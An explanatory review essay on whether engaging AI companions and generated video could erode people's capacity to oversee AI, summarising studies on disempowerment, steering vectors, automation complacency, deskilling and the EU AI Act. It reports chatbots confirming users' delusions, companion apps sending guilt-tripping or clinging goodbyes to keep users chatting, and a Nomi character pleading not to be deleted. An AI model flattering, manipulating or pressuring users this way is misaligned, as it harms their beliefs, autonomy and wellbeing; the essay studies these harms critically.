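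*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 for signs of harmful influence. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Claude models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

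Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these conversations, the user believed they were the target of a surveillance plot, and the chatbot agreed. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would produce 76,000 severe cases. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

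Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often with regret, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. User approval therefore offers little protection against this kind of harm, because people can't mark down errors they haven't noticed.

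Developers don't have to train a chatbot directly on user approval, however. The researchers had one Claude model write 3,600 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, kept the 360 that worked best, and had another Claude model generate 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best ones. Disempowering answers were about as common among those it picked as among the rest. The preference model therefore didn't discourage such answers, but it also didn't strongly reward them, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have.

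People choose which conversations to rate, and those who rate them may differ from other users. More importantly, these results are about bad influence rather than compulsion. Someone can enjoy being told they are right and then close the app. To learn whether a chatbot's manner affects how much people want to come back, researchers need to vary it and follow the same people over time.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

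*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 adults in the UK. The trials varied how far a model behaved as if it wanted a personal bond. At one extreme, the model joked, described supposed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At the other, it was cold and formal.

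As a language model processes text, it turns each piece of a word into a long list of numbers, which its layers change step by step. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those numbers at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's own list, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose, where a dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged. To find $v$, Kirk and colleagues used thousands of pairs, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one distant reply. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely.

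Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 people to one of five doses from −1 to +1. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their personal lives or about British politics. Half had a model that could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people talked to a model once and answered more questions a month later.

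The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones in the main trial. All ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference with relationship-seeking AI | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell at all doses, faster at higher ones |
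| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose at all doses, faster at higher ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the start and end |

Ratings of relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, as people got used to them. This explains only about half of the narrowing difference in the first row. The rest came from the distant, businesslike models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session as people grew to like them more. Raters who see only one conversation will miss both changes, so a company that trains on their preferences will overestimate how much its users want a chatbot that acts like a friend.

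Meanwhile, attachment grew. This pattern resembles the split between wanting and liking in addiction, though in a much milder form. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect ordinary reluctance to see something end. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The rate was highest with moderately relationship-seeking models, but did not differ clearly between the relationship-seeking and distant groups as a whole. People who had used the model for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those who had used it once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

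Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. About a quarter of people would fall into this group if both trends were random noise, so the percentage isn't alarming by itself. Comparing the models is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, one more in every 11 did.

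Relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this effect faded too. After a month, it had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD) and no clear difference to loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD better, margin of error about 0.06). Both groups in this comparison used a chatbot, so it doesn't test whether chatbots in general help. The closest evidence on that comes from comparing the two trials, although the researchers again had not assigned people to them at random. People who discussed their personal lives with a chatbot every weekday ended up about as well as people who had used one once, and people who discussed politics ended up slightly better (0.09 SD).

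Surprisingly, memory of earlier conversations did not make the model more engaging or likeable, although participants could easily tell whether the model had it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week. At first participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Users seem to bring much of the relationship with them, which may help explain why memory made so little difference.

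This counts against the idea that generated content is so powerful because it is tailored to the individual. It doesn't rule the idea out, since adding a summary of past chats is a crude way to tailor a chatbot. Neither team trained a model on one person's reactions, which is what writers such as Sohl-Dickstein fear.

The main limitation of Kirk and colleagues' trials is that they paid participants £12 an hour, plus a bonus for each completed week, so coming back every day was part of a job. The evidence of wanting therefore rests mostly on what participants said about sadness and future plans, not on whether they chose the chatbot over other activities. People would have to make that choice for a chatbot to weaken oversight.

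### Why moderate warmth worked best

Of the five doses, +0.5 produced the most engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship. The warmest model, at +1, produced less of all three. This may seem to contradict the superstimulus account, in which exaggerating a cue strengthens the response.

However, a response that peaks and then declines can still be stronger at its peak than the response to any natural stimulus. Gull chicks pecked less at a very thick rod than at a thinner one, yet in some tests the best rods still drew more pecks than a model of a gull's head. Here, the peak should be compared with the response to a good human friend. Kirk and colleagues did not ask participants to rate their friends on the same scales, so their trials don't allow that comparison.

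The peak suggests that a company that kept making its chatbot slightly warmer, and kept every change that users liked, would probably stop at a dose of around 0.5. The researchers had another model score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.3.

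A chatbot might do better by giving different people different doses. Suppose that half of users prefer a dose of 0 and half prefer a dose of 1. Each user gives the chatbot 60 points at their favourite dose and $40d^2$ fewer points at a distance $d$ from it. At a dose of 0.5, everyone gives it 50, the highest average any single dose can achieve. A chatbot that learned each user's favourite dose would get 60 from everyone. The average curve therefore understates the rating a personalised system could reach, although the gain in this example is modest.

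Companies can also vary other features, such as a chatbot's humour, voice, plot or the timing of its messages, so a peak in the effect of warmth doesn't limit the effect of all these features together. Still, the peak is evidence against the simplest fear, that companies could make chatbots ever more gripping by making them ever more affectionate, because beyond a certain point affection from a machine puts people off.

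### The needy goodbye

Companies can also try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six popular companion apps and end each one with a goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer. A few acted out physically holding the user back. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

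The contrast with Flourish suggests that companies could avoid such replies, but it doesn't show that the other companies planned them. Users write many of the characters on some of these apps, and a model that has learned from romantic fiction may well write replies like a clingy lover's without any training on engagement.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies to the goodbye, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

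| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 | 3.6 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| The user hasn't answered yet | 55 | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too early | 43 | 1.0 |
| The chatbot exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than the friendly reply did, by an average of at most a minute and a half. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the most successful reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Among 250 participants who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

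An app would record all this as higher engagement, but much of it came from people trying to leave a conversation, which is nearly the opposite of how people respond to a superstimulus. In a further experiment, such replies made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. A company that tested the replies for a week might see higher engagement, keep using them, and lose customers over the following year.

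*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that needy replies make a companion harder to leave because the user would be giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who appears to need them. On this account, time spent caring for a chatbot could replace time spent caring for people.

The experiment gives this account little support so far. The neediest of the five replies kept people chatting for the shortest time, and guilt did not explain any of the effects. But participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and few people feel responsible for someone they have just met. If the account is right, such appeals will work better on users with a strong attachment, such as someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

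Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. They recorded 276 examples of dark patterns, designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. In three of the apps, users gain levels by interacting with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. Three reward users for opening the app each day, and Linky includes slot-machine games. When the researchers wrote that they were going to delete Nomi, the character asked them not to go and said it would miss them.

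Most of these tricks come from mobile games and would work without AI. Some also make the apps less absorbing. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen advertisement every time the user opens a chat, and the pictures the apps generated during testing were often poor. The companies want money, and often give up some engagement to get it. Rauh and colleagues did not measure how any of this affects users, and these apps change quickly.

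### Comfort and loneliness

AI companions help some people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. The relief recurred with daily use over a week, but people did not become less lonely overall.

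Other benefits may last longer. In a six-week trial, students who received a wellness companion reported better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than students who did not. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. Self-reports can't prove this, but even a small real effect would matter a great deal.

Human company still seems to work better when it is available. In another experiment in the same review, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

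Findings on regular users are more worrying, but cause and effect are hard to separate. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than those who used it for other reasons. The difference was about as large as the wellbeing gap between single people and people with partners. It was larger for companionship users who used the chatbots intensively or told them a lot about themselves.

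However, intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, so the survey doesn't support the simple claim that more use makes people unhappier. Unhappy people may also be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and users with few close friends and relatives were more likely to do so. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that chatbots made up for having few close relationships. People with small social circles reported lower wellbeing whether or not they used chatbots mainly for company.

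Following people over time helps to separate cause from effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that lonely people turn to chatbots for company, which may then make them lonelier. Some users could get stuck in this loop even if each conversation made them feel better. But a third factor, such as a slow divorce, might also make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot.

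Random assignment removes that problem, but only for the groups a trial compares. OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomised trial of extended chatbot use in which every participant used a chatbot. A trial like this can show that one kind of chatbot or conversation leaves people lonelier than another, but not whether they would have been less lonely without a chatbot.

### Are companions superstimuli?

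An AI companion is always available, rarely criticises and will discuss the user's problems for as long as the user wants. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that this combination produces unusually strong attachment, which is close to saying that companions are superstimuli. Its best evidence is a survey in which Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

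Most people who try Replika don't become regular users, so those who do are probably the ones who find it most attractive or have the fewest alternatives. Ordinary ChatGPT users felt less close to it than to any of the people they were asked about. In a survey of American teenagers, most of whom had tried an AI companion, 31% found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends. That is a large minority for such a new technology, but it suggests that most teenagers still find talking to friends more satisfying.

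For some people, an AI companion may already be more attractive than the human company they can get. To count as a superstimulus, it would have to be more attractive than good human company, and nobody has shown that. Companions could still affect oversight without meeting this definition, because many people lack good company, and a lonely engineer could become absorbed in an ordinary substitute for friendship. More friends would be a remedy in that case, whereas a true superstimulus would compete even with good friends.

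### Generated video

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app where users make such videos and scroll through each other's. Both looked like tests of whether AI-generated content would outcompete human-made content.

The two apps test only part of the fear. In both, people thought of an idea, typed a prompt and shared the result, and a recommender then chose which finished clips to show. Neither app generated video live, changing it second by second as one viewer reacted.

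Whether generated clips can outcompete filmed ones depends on how many of each there are. Suppose that the average generated clip is 1 SD less appealing than the average filmed one. On an obscure subject, such as restoring Soviet tractors, there might be only 10 filmed clips, and the best would be about 1.5 SD above the filmed average. A generator could make 1,000 clips, and the best would be about 3.2 SD above the generated average, or 2.2 SD above the filmed average. The best generated clip would therefore outcompete the best filmed one, if the system could identify it.

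People have already filmed millions of clips of popular subjects such as cats. With a million filmed clips and a million generated ones, the best filmed clip would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the filmed average and the best generated clip about 3.9 above it, so the best clip overall would be a filmed one. Generated video should therefore gain viewers first among people whose tastes human creators serve badly, since most people's favourite subjects already have more good videos than anyone could watch.

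Downloads and total views are poor measures of whether generated video holds people's attention better than filmed video. Many people will try a new app once out of curiosity, and a platform full of generated clips will record many views of them because it offers little else. A better test would mix generated and filmed clips on the same subjects in one feed, show them to random groups of users for several months, and compare how long people watched and whether they came back. The test would need to run that long because novelty wears off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a chatbot's extra appeal shrank by more than half over twenty short conversations.

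## What people need in order to oversee AI

The fourth premise is that oversight of AI depends on enough of the right people being motivated and able to do it. An absorbing chatbot or video feed could weaken oversight only by taking away something overseers need.

### The four parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is the motivation, attention, skill and authority that people need in order to oversee an AI system.

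- Motivation is the willingness to make the effort of checking when something easier or more pleasant is available.
- Attention means keeping one's mind on the system's output for long enough to notice a fault.
- Skill means knowing what a good output looks like, recognising a bad one and knowing what to do about it.
- Authority is the power to reject an output or stop the system, without paying an unreasonable price for using that power.

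A person can have plenty of one part of the capacity to oversee AI and none of another. For example, an expert whose warnings nobody has to read has skill but no authority. This capacity also depends on the system, so someone who could check last year's model may be unable to check this year's.

| Overseers | What they do | What they need most |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday users | Decide whether to believe an answer and act on it | Motivation, and skill in unfamiliar subjects |
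| Operators and reviewers at work | Check individual outputs, such as flagged payments | Attention, and authority to slow the work down |
| Staff at AI companies | Test models and watch for misbehaviour | Skill at finding new kinds of fault, and authority to delay a launch |
| Regulators | Inspect companies and enforce rules | Skill, and authority to demand information |
| Legislators | Write the rules and fund the regulators | Motivation to deal with a technical subject |
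| Voters | Choose the legislators | Motivation |

Users rarely lack the authority to oversee a chatbot, because they can ignore its advice without asking anyone. Voters have authority only as a group, and one vote almost never decides an election. A voter therefore has little selfish reason to study AI policy, however dull or exciting the other ways to spend the time are.

Nearly all the experiments on oversight capacity concern people who check things at work, probably because the tumours a doctor missed are much easier to count than the questions a legislator failed to ask.

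### How small losses multiply

A fault gets corrected only if somebody examines the output that contains it, notices the fault and then acts. A simple model multiplies the three steps:

$$\text{faults corrected} = F \times e \times d \times a$$

Here $F$ is the number of faults, $e$ is the share of faults that are in outputs somebody examines, $d$ is the share of faults in those outputs that the examiner detects, and $a$ is the share of detected faults that somebody acts on. Motivation and attention mainly affect $e$, attention and skill mainly affect $d$, and authority mainly affects $a$.

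Suppose there are 10 faults, and people must complete three steps to correct each one. If each step succeeds for 90% of the faults that reach it, people correct $10 \times 0.9^3$, or about 7.3 of them. If each step succeeds for 70%, they correct about 3.4. People then correct fewer than half as many faults, even though each step is only 22% less effective, so a manager who looked at only one step might not see much wrong.

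The share $e$ is the fraction of faults examined, not the fraction of outputs. A reviewer who reads only the riskiest fifth of the outputs might still examine 80% of the faults. The model also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a reviewer who rejected every output would correct all 10 faults but make the system useless.

Results can also improve while oversight weakens, if the system itself gets better. If a system has 10 faults and each share is 0.9, 2.7 faults remain. If the system improves to 4 faults and each share drops to 0.7, 2.6 remain. But people may be worse off than the count suggests if the remaining faults are more serious or harder to spot.

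### Keeping watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. After about half an hour they began to miss more of the jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

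Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might start to miss more faulty outputs. Suppose she at first flags 80 of every 100 faulty outputs and 10 of every 100 sound ones. If an hour later she flags 60 faulty ones and 3 sound ones, she can still tell them apart about as well as before, but she now wants stronger evidence before flagging an output. If she instead flags 60 faulty ones and still flags 10 sound ones, her ability to tell them apart has declined.

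Klein and Feltmate find that people often become more reluctant to report a target as time passes. Researchers still dispute how often people's ability to detect targets declines. In many experiments, people give almost no false alarms even at the start. The false alarm rate can then hardly fall, so growing reluctance can look like lost ability. People may also stop watching for a while and miss every target that appears during that time.

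One explanation for the reluctance is that people at first expect too many targets, then adjust as they learn how rare they are. This could easily happen to someone who checks AI. If a system makes one error in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer reads 200 a day, she will come across about one error a week and may come to expect none.

Laboratory tasks are artificial, though, and missing a jump of the clock hand harms nobody. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the vigilance decrement in real work. It analysed the decisions of 360 experts who examined breast scans of about 1.07 million women in England. About 1 woman in 100 had a cancer that appeared at screening or within three years. The experts worked at their own pace and took breaks when they liked.

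The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall, even after they had read 200 women's scans without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. They apparently became more reluctant to call women back as they read more scans.

The researchers did not randomly assign experts to long or short sessions, but the pattern held when they compared only sessions of at least a given length. When two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, the pattern also held for both, so easier cases at the end can't explain it.

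Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of vigilance in real work, with mixed results. In one, covering 610,000 women in Norway, experts found about 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms by the hundredth case in a batch. The half-hour limit is therefore a poor general rule. Skilled people can stay alert for rare targets when they control the pace and the stakes are high. But it would be rash to expect the same of a clerk who must approve a fixed number of AI outputs every hour.

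Too much checking can also be a problem. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who used AI. Those whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Some described a mental fog and said they kept rereading the same things. The survey can't establish that oversight caused the fatigue, since people in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and feel more tired.

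Hallsworth also links motivation to authority. People try harder, even at repetitive work, when they feel they can affect the outcome, and they feel less responsible when they lose that feeling. If so, a reviewer whose objections never change anything may soon stop looking for reasons to object. In the model, a low $a$ would then also lower $e$.

### Trusting a machine that usually works

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. It differs from the vigilance decrement, a decline in attention that sets in during a single session and doesn't depend on trusting a machine.

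In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments and found that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not fix it. They also examined automation bias, in which people follow a machine's bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Two reviewers who see the same AI recommendation may therefore make the same mistake and provide much less protection than two who work independently.

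Checking AI outputs less is sometimes sensible. If a system makes one error in 1,000 outputs and each check takes five minutes, a reviewer will spend about 83 hours finding one error. That could be worthwhile if the error is a missed cancer, but not if it is a misspelt name. People are complacent when they check less than the stakes justify, so an experimenter can't identify complacency from the amount of checking alone.

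The 2010 review predates modern AI, but newer medical studies found similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews nine main studies of doctors and AI. In some of them, people read scans much less accurately when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another, wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works. Sánchez considers this evidence weaker than the evidence of benefit because it comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits.

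The evidence that AI helps is strong for some tasks. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Such a result may be worth some loss of human attention.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. In a randomised trial of difficult diagnoses, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, those who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently failed to get or accept much of the help it could have given. GPT-4 is now an old model, but an overseer can still introduce errors by overruling a system that was right.

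Chatbots may encourage complacency in a way that older machines did not. Hallsworth argues that chatbots' caveats and apparent second thoughts make them seem to be supervising themselves carefully already, so the human relaxes. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, similarly argue that people mistake fluent writing for accurate writing and stop checking too soon. Both arguments are plausible, but neither work tests its argument on people.

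### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor can notice when such a tool misses something only if they can find adenomas without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from a period of about three months after it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The margin of error for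 this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A fall of that size could matter for patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for workload. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

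In the study's second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies even with the AI switched on, down from 28.4% before they had it. In most trials AI raises detection, so either the doctors had become worse both with and without AI, or the patients and working conditions had changed.

The doctors may not have lost a skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and a few months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, their motivation and attention might return much faster than a lost skill would.

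*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
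|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the study lasted long enough for beginners to improve for other reasons. Among the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

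The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But people who oversee AI usually go on working with it, so the effect could persist for them.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that doctors' performance without AI did not decline, and that those who started with high detection rates improved faster. The research team included developers of the AI system. Routine AI use may lower unaided performance for a while, but the three studies don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

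People who never acquire a skill may be worse off than experts who neglect one. Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes research on software developers learning a new programming language. Those who let AI write or repair their code understood the language less well and had more trouble finding errors, while those who asked the AI to explain concepts understood the language better. Developers would need to be able to find errors if they later had to check the AI's code.

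In an essay-writing study described in the same report, people who first wrote on their own and then gained access to AI remembered their essays better and wrote better ones than people who had used AI from the start. Those who started with AI also showed weaker brain activity, even after they lost access to it. Both findings fit the idea that people need practice before they can think critically about AI's work. But the Centre doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, and brain activity while writing an essay is a very indirect measure of whether someone could catch a false claim.

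Hallsworth quotes an employee of the AI company Anthropic who was less worried about losing the ability to do tasks without AI than about losing the ability to use AI safely for those tasks.

### Four routes to the same missed fault

The findings from Mackworth's clock test and the colonoscopy studies support the premise that oversight depends on motivation and ability, but they are not evidence about superstimuli. Mackworth's clock was dull, while the colonoscopy tools draw boxes on a screen and make sound alerts that some endoscopists found disturbing. People can therefore lose attention, and perhaps skill, while working with tools that are dull, useful or mildly annoying.

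Researchers and commentators often treat several different problems as one. For example, a reviewer at an insurance company might approve an AI's wrong decision for at least four reasons.

- Distraction: she was watching videos on her phone and did not read the decision.
- Attachment: she has chatted with the assistant every day for a year, and does not want to report a fault that might lead the company to replace it.
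- Deference: she read the decision and had a doubt, but assumed that the AI knew better.
- Deskilling: she read it carefully, but after years of approving the AI's decisions she could no longer see what was wrong.

The mistake looks the same in the company's records each time. To find the cause, the company would have to change one thing and see whether she still made the mistake.

| Route | Part it mainly weakens | Does it require an absorbing product? | What would reveal it |
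|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Attention | No, since email or other work can distract too | She catches the fault when her phone is in another room |
| Attachment | Motivation | Yes, an AI that people grow fond of | She reports the same fault in a system she doesn't know |
| Deference | Motivation to question the AI | No | She catches the fault if she has to decide before seeing the AI's answer |
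| Deskilling | Skill | No | She misses the fault even when she works alone and tries hard |

These routes can reinforce one another. Someone who is fond of a chatbot may also defer to it, as some users seem to have done in the Claude conversations that had disempowerment potential. Someone who defers for years gets no practice at disagreeing and may lose the skill. But only distraction and attachment could involve a superstimulus. If people fail to oversee AI mostly because they defer to it or lose their skills, making chatbots and feeds less absorbing would not solve most of the problem.

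### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. It does not require it for ordinary chatbot conversations.

Article 14 of the Act mainly addresses the companies that build high-risk systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

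- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor how it works
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

When a system identifies someone at a distance, such as by their face, at least two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

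These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the 2027 date covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

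Hallsworth objects that the Act leaves open whether overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation they need, and how long they could keep it up. He overstates the problem with skill, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act therefore covers two of the four parts, at least on paper.

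The objection is much stronger on attention and motivation. Article 14 mentions people's tendency to rely too much on AI, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and Mackworth found that urging people to concentrate did not keep them alert. The Act does even less to help a reviewer who fully understands the risk but would rather do something else.

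A defender of the Act could reply that no law can make people care about their work, and that the details belong outside the law. Danish Standards explains that the delay gives companies time to obtain technical standards, which are meant to turn the legal requirements into practical procedures. These standards could cover workloads and breaks.

If they don't, the gain may be limited. With 10 faults and each share at 0.7, people correct about 3.4. If the law gave overseers enough authority that they acted on every fault they detected, they would correct 4.9, still fewer than half.

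## Does absorption in AI experiences weaken oversight?

No study appears to have directly measured whether people who become absorbed in AI experiences get worse at overseeing AI. Researchers could test this by recruiting several hundred people who check AI outputs for a living, giving a random half of them an engaging companion or video app for six months, and counting how many planted errors each group missed. In *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) consider it too early for any reliable analysis of how AI affects the brain and thinking.

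The closest evidence tests parts of the third and fourth premises separately. Some studies examine how phones and short videos relate to attention, and others examine how television and the internet relate to civic life. A few cases show what people do when a company takes away an AI they are fond of. Most of this research concerns older media, and AI products might have stronger, weaker or different effects.

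### Attention with and without a phone

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 people who agreed to block internet access on their phones for two weeks. An app enforced the block and recorded whether it was on. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online with a computer. One randomly assigned group started immediately and the other started two weeks later, so the second group served as a comparison for the first.

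The attention test resembled Mackworth's clock. Pictures faded slowly into one another, and participants had to respond to the common kind and hold back when a rare kind appeared. In the first group, phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, and attention improved. The second group's attention did not change while the group waited its turn, which suggests that practice at the test does not explain the first group's gain. The second group then improved by a similar amount during its own two weeks of the intervention.

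Across both groups, the average improvement was 0.23 times the standard deviation of people's changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 59 people in 100 improved, compared with 50 if the block had no effect. Castelo and colleagues compare the gain to being ten years younger, which also means that ten years of ageing make little difference to this test. They also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of attention, mental health and wellbeing, but 87.5% would have done so if each measure had independently had an even chance of going up or down.

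Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis still included those who gave up on the block, as long as they completed all the surveys, so the low number does not invalidate the result. But people who dropped out of the study had worse attention to begin with, and the results may not apply to them.

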